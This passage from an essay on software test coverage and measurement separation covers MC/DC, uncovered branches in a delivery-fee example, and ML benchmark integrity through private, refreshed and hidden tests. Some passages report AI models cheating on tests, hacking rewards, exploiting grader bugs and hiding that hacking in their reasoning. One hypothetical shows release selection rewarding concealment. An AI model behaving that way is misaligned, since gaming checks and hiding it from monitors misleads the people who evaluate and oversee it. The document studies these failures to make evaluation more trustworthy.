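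Some programmers then concluded that coverage is useless altogether. ploeh blog's *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025) calls this a garbled version of the advice. *How coverage can be used (and abused) to guide testing* (Aniche, 2022) recommends using coverage to augment a test suite.

### What an uncovered branch can reveal

Suppose a shop's written rule is that delivery costs 5, but is free for members and for orders of 50 or more. The programmer has written this function:

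```
def fee(total, member, weight):
    charge = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        charge = 0
    if weight > 30:
        charge = charge + 20
    return charge
```

A tester working from the rule tries orders of 50 and 49 from a non-member and an order of 49 from a member. The rule doesn't include weight, so the tester uses a 2 kg parcel in every test. All three tests pass, but the line that adds 20 never runs.

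NASA's software engineering handbook lists four things that such a gap can mean, and each requires a different response:

| Meaning of the gap | In this example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The courier charges extra for heavy parcels, but nobody wrote this down | Write the requirement, then test it |
| Missing test | The rule mentions heavy parcels, but the tester overlooked them | Write the test from the rule |
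| Dead code | The shop no longer uses that courier | Delete the branch |
| Deactivated code | The branch serves another shop and is switched off here | Explain why it cannot run here |

The tester asks the programmer, who remembers the courier's surcharge, so the requirement is missing. Before writing it down, the tester checks with the shop's owner, who says members should never pay for delivery, however heavy the parcel. In a test of the new requirement, a member orders a 31 kg parcel. The fee should be 0, but the function returns 20.

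A test generator could have closed the gap immediately:

```
assert fee(0, False, 31) == 25
```

This test is correct, and it would catch a later change to the surcharge. It also brings statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC to 100%, so nobody has a reason to ask about the branch, and members continue to pay for heavy parcels. If the generator had chosen a member, it would have recorded 20 as the expected result, and the test would have failed when someone fixed the bug.

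A gap can also mean that the code is wrong. In one of Hayhurst's examples, the requirement is `A and (B xor C)`, where "xor" is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The programmer types `B and (B xor C)` by mistake. These four tests come from the requirement:

| A | B | C | Required result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | false |
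| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | true | true | false | false |

Every test passes. The tests would satisfy MC/DC if the code were correct, but they do not satisfy it on the faulty code, because no test shows the effect of making the `B` inside the brackets false while the first condition is true. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to find the missing case might try A true, B false and C true, for which the code should return true but returns false.

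A generator working from the code would look for an input that makes `B` true in one place and false in the other. No such input exists, so the generator would report that the gap cannot be closed. A team that accepted this as an ordinary limit of the criterion would miss the bug.

A case study of a real project by Dupuy and Leveson, cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, also supports checking coverage after testing. Engineers first tested software from its specification and then added tests to satisfy MC/DC. The added tests found important errors, and reaching MC/DC did not cost significantly more than reaching weaker levels of coverage. But this was a single case, and the quoted result doesn't show whether the same number of extra tests chosen in another way would have found as much. Gay and colleagues did compare suites of equal size, and found that filtering random tests by coverage gave modest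 gains on the avionics programs.

Generators can also help with the third step. In a 2013 post, Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, called blindly generating tests for a coverage figure "a very bad way of testing software". It proposed generating an input for each uncovered piece of code and comparing the input and output with the requirements. If they agree, the suite lacked a test, but if they don't, the code may do something nobody specified. The company was still researching this use, so the post gives no results.

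### Private, refreshed and hidden tests in machine learning

Machine-learning developers usually cannot derive a model from written requirements, so they keep training separate from evaluation by restricting who or what can use the test.

Private test sets work well when people use them rarely. Kaggle uses its private data only once per competition, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in its competitions. Privacy prevents memorisation, but luck can still inflate the best score when thousands are reported, as they are on the ARC Prize's private tasks. Mechanisms such as the Ladder limit this inflation by revealing less about each score.

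Refreshed tests replace questions that developers may have trained on. Zhang and colleagues re-tested models on new school maths questions and found that some families of models had inflated scores. The main difficulty is making the new questions as hard as the old ones. Recht and colleagues think their new ImageNet images were harder than the originals, so a lower score on a refreshed test does not prove overfitting. Test makers also have to refresh the questions again as scores rise, and each replacement can have its own faults, as SWE-Bench Pro did.

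Some of the most direct evidence is for hidden tests. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered honest scores, probably because a programmer who can run the tests learns from the failures. One compromise is to let the agent run one set of tests and grade it on another, provided that both sets follow from the task description. Some of SWE-bench's hidden tests did not meet this condition, so a model could pass them only by guessing or remembering details that the description left out.

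An outside evaluator has less interest in a flattering result than the developer does. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated. But the scores an outside evaluator publishes can still be selected. Chatbot Arena, an outside leaderboard, let some companies publish only their best result. An evaluator offers more protection if it keeps its questions secret and publishes every result. No study discussed here compares inside and outside evaluations of the same models under the same conditions, so how much outside evaluation helps is unknown.

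Developers can also withhold a measure from training. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it cites the training run in which concealed hacking increased as an example of why. Google compared that run with one whose grader could not see the reasoning. The comparison is good evidence that withholding a measure helps to preserve it, though it covers only one pair of runs. The protection also depends on how developers use the measure after training. If a company trained ten models and released the one whose reasoning contained the fewest signs of cheating, it would favour models that conceal their cheating, even though no grader had penalised the reasoning.

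### Three objections to separation

Gay and colleagues point out that people can turn any adequacy criterion into a target, and think some testers will inevitably do so to save time. The incentive in aviation is strong. In a 1999 industry survey reported by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, 74% of respondents said the cost of meeting the MC/DC requirement was substantial or nearly prohibitive.

Gay and colleagues add that measuring coverage only after generating the tests "relies on the honesty of the tester", because the standard does not require testers to work in that order. The clarification that Hayhurst quotes is stricter than this suggests, since it excludes tests written from the code. Hayhurst also gives certification authorities a list of questions to ask, including whether the inputs for each test came from the requirements. But the tester's honesty still matters, because someone could generate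 an input from the code and then link it to a requirement that fits. The finished test would look the same as one written from the requirement. A team could make this harder by having testers submit their suite before anyone runs the coverage tool, much as Kaggle competitors submit their final models before seeing the private scores.

Requirements coverage can also become a target for test generation. In *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development*, Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues (2006) observed that engineers had no objective way to measure how well tests covered informal requirements. They defined coverage measures for requirements written in a formal language and experimented with generating tests to satisfy them. Those tests are independent of the code, but when they are generated to satisfy requirements coverage, that measure has the same weakness as code coverage, because a generator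 can do the minimum needed to cover each requirement.

Tests based on requirements are also less independent of the code when the requirements are very detailed. In Wong's interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that teams should measure coverage with tests based on low-level requirements, which describe the software's intended behaviour. One of Hayhurst's examples of a low-level requirement is to set x to twice the value of y. A test based on this requirement can catch a coding error, but not a mistake in the requirement itself.

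The second objection is that writing a test for each coverage gap makes the tests depend on the measure again. Suppose the requirements describe 100 cases, of which 60 have their own branch in the code and 40, such as boundary values, do not. A tester who overlooks one case in five misses about 12 from the first group and 8 from the second. The tests then cover 80% of the branches and check 80% of all cases. If the tester adds the 12 missing branch tests, coverage rises to 100%, but the suite checks only 92 of the 100 cases.

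Filling the gaps improved the suite but made the estimate unreliable. In a remark quoted by Fowler, Marick says that a part of a suite with weaknesses that coverage can detect probably has others that it can't, so closing the visible gaps removes the warning about the rest. A team can keep this information by recording the coverage of its first run, before anyone has looked at the gaps, and by asking what the gaps have in common. If most of the 12 overlooked cases involve error handling, the tester knows to look there for the other 8.

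The third objection is that separation wastes a useful signal. Coverage guidance makes fuzzers far more effective, and tests generated for coverage beat random ones on the shuttle-docking program. Gay and colleagues themselves note that random testing is hard to beat when tests take few resources to run, but that aiming for a strong criterion may be sensible when each test needs time on shared hardware. OpenAI similarly found that light training pressure on a model's reasoning could improve its behaviour. In such cases, developers give up a real benefit if they don't use the measure, and they have to weigh that benefit against the value of a number they can still trust.

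### Optimising one measure and reporting another

A common compromise is to guide the work with one measure and judge the result with another. Ockhamareto trained a model to kill mutants and also tested it on mistakes made by human programmers. Böhme and colleagues recommend developing a fuzzer on different programs from those used in the final evaluation.

Arefin, Hemmati and Loewen (2018), in *Evaluating Specification-level MC/DC Criterion in Model-based Testing of Safety Critical Systems*, tried this compromise at MicroPilot, a company that makes drone autopilots. Their tool generated tests from a state machine, a diagram of the system's modes and the conditions for moving between them. The usual target is to trigger every transition once. Arefin and colleagues instead aimed for MC/DC on the diagram's conditions, then measured coverage of the source code.

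For one flight command, the new target raised condition and decision coverage of the code by about 33 percentage points. The tests also found three new faults and two places where the code still followed an outdated specification. The improvement may be partly due to the larger number of tests. A path through two transitions with three conditions each needs up to 16 combinations for MC/DC, whereas a single test could trigger both transitions. The study therefore shows that the compromise is practical, but not that it works better than an equally large suite generated another way.

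How independent must the two measures be? Suppose each candidate has a true quality V and two scores, M₁ = V + e₁ and M₂ = V + e₂. V and both errors have mean 0 and variance 1, all are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of V but have correlation ρ with each other. The covariance of the two scores is 1 + ρ and the variance of M₁ is 2, so for a candidate with M₁ = m,

E[V | M₁ = m] = m/2, and E[M₂ | M₁ = m] = m(1 + ρ)/2.

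The table applies this to the candidate with the best first score out of 1,000, which is about 4.6 on average.

| Correlation between the errors | Expected true quality | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The second score is a trustworthy estimate only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A high correlation between the scores does not show that their errors are related, since two accurate measures of the same quality will also agree. It is more useful to list the ways of raising the first score without improving quality and check whether they would also raise the second.

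Statement coverage and MC/DC are a poor pair by this test, because tests without assertions can raise both and neither reveals missing code. Mutation score pairs better with coverage if a mutant counts as killed only when a test fails, but it cannot reveal missing code either. Finding missing code takes tests based on the requirements or reports from users. In the work of Arefin and colleagues, source-code coverage can reveal code that the diagram leaves out, but neither measure can reveal behaviour missing from both the diagram and the code.

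A language model can't answer fresh maths problems by recalling memorised answers, but practice with the format can still raise its score. Anthropic's wider safety assessment was more independent of the company's test dilemmas, so it could distinguish two models that looked equally safe in those dilemmas. However, a second measure stops being independent once developers start using it to choose between models.

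### When the check is nearly the goal

Separation matters because work can score well without having the quality people want. In some tasks, the gap between score and quality is very small. For example, a proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If the checker works and the statement is the right one, any proof it accepts establishes the result, even if a model produced the proof after a million failed attempts and a reward for every success. Developers can therefore use the checker as both the training target and the final test.

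The main risk moves to the statement. Suppose someone wants a proof that the original delivery-fee function, without the weight surcharge, is correct, and writes this property:

- For every order, the fee is either 0 or 5.

A function that always returns 0 satisfies it. A complete property would rule that function out:

- For every order, the fee is 0 if the total is at least 50 or the customer is a member, and 5 otherwise.

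If the shop's owner had meant "more than 50", a program could satisfy even this version and still charge the wrong fee. Statements can also be empty. A theorem about every order whose total is both below 0 and above 50 is true of any program, because no such order exists.

Heimdahl and colleagues make a similar distinction for software developed from a formal model. Engineers could fully automate the tests that compare the code with the model, because they assume the model is correct and use it as the oracle. They can also generate inputs for testing the model itself, but the expected results must come from the informal requirements or from domain experts. Otherwise, an error in the model would become the standard for judging the code.

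The people who rely on a proof should write or review the statement separately from whoever searches for the proof, because a model that could choose both would score well by choosing statements that are easy to prove. The reviewers also need to check which assumptions the proof adds, since a false assumption can make anything provable. A search rewarded for every accepted proof may exploit bugs in the checker, as coding models have exploited bugs in graders. Running the proof through a second checker with different code reduces that risk.

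Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave out something people want. A proof about source code does not cover faults in the hardware that runs it, and mathematicians often want a proof to explain why a result is true. A checker does not measure how well a proof explains a result, so training a model only to produce accepted proofs does not reward clear explanations.
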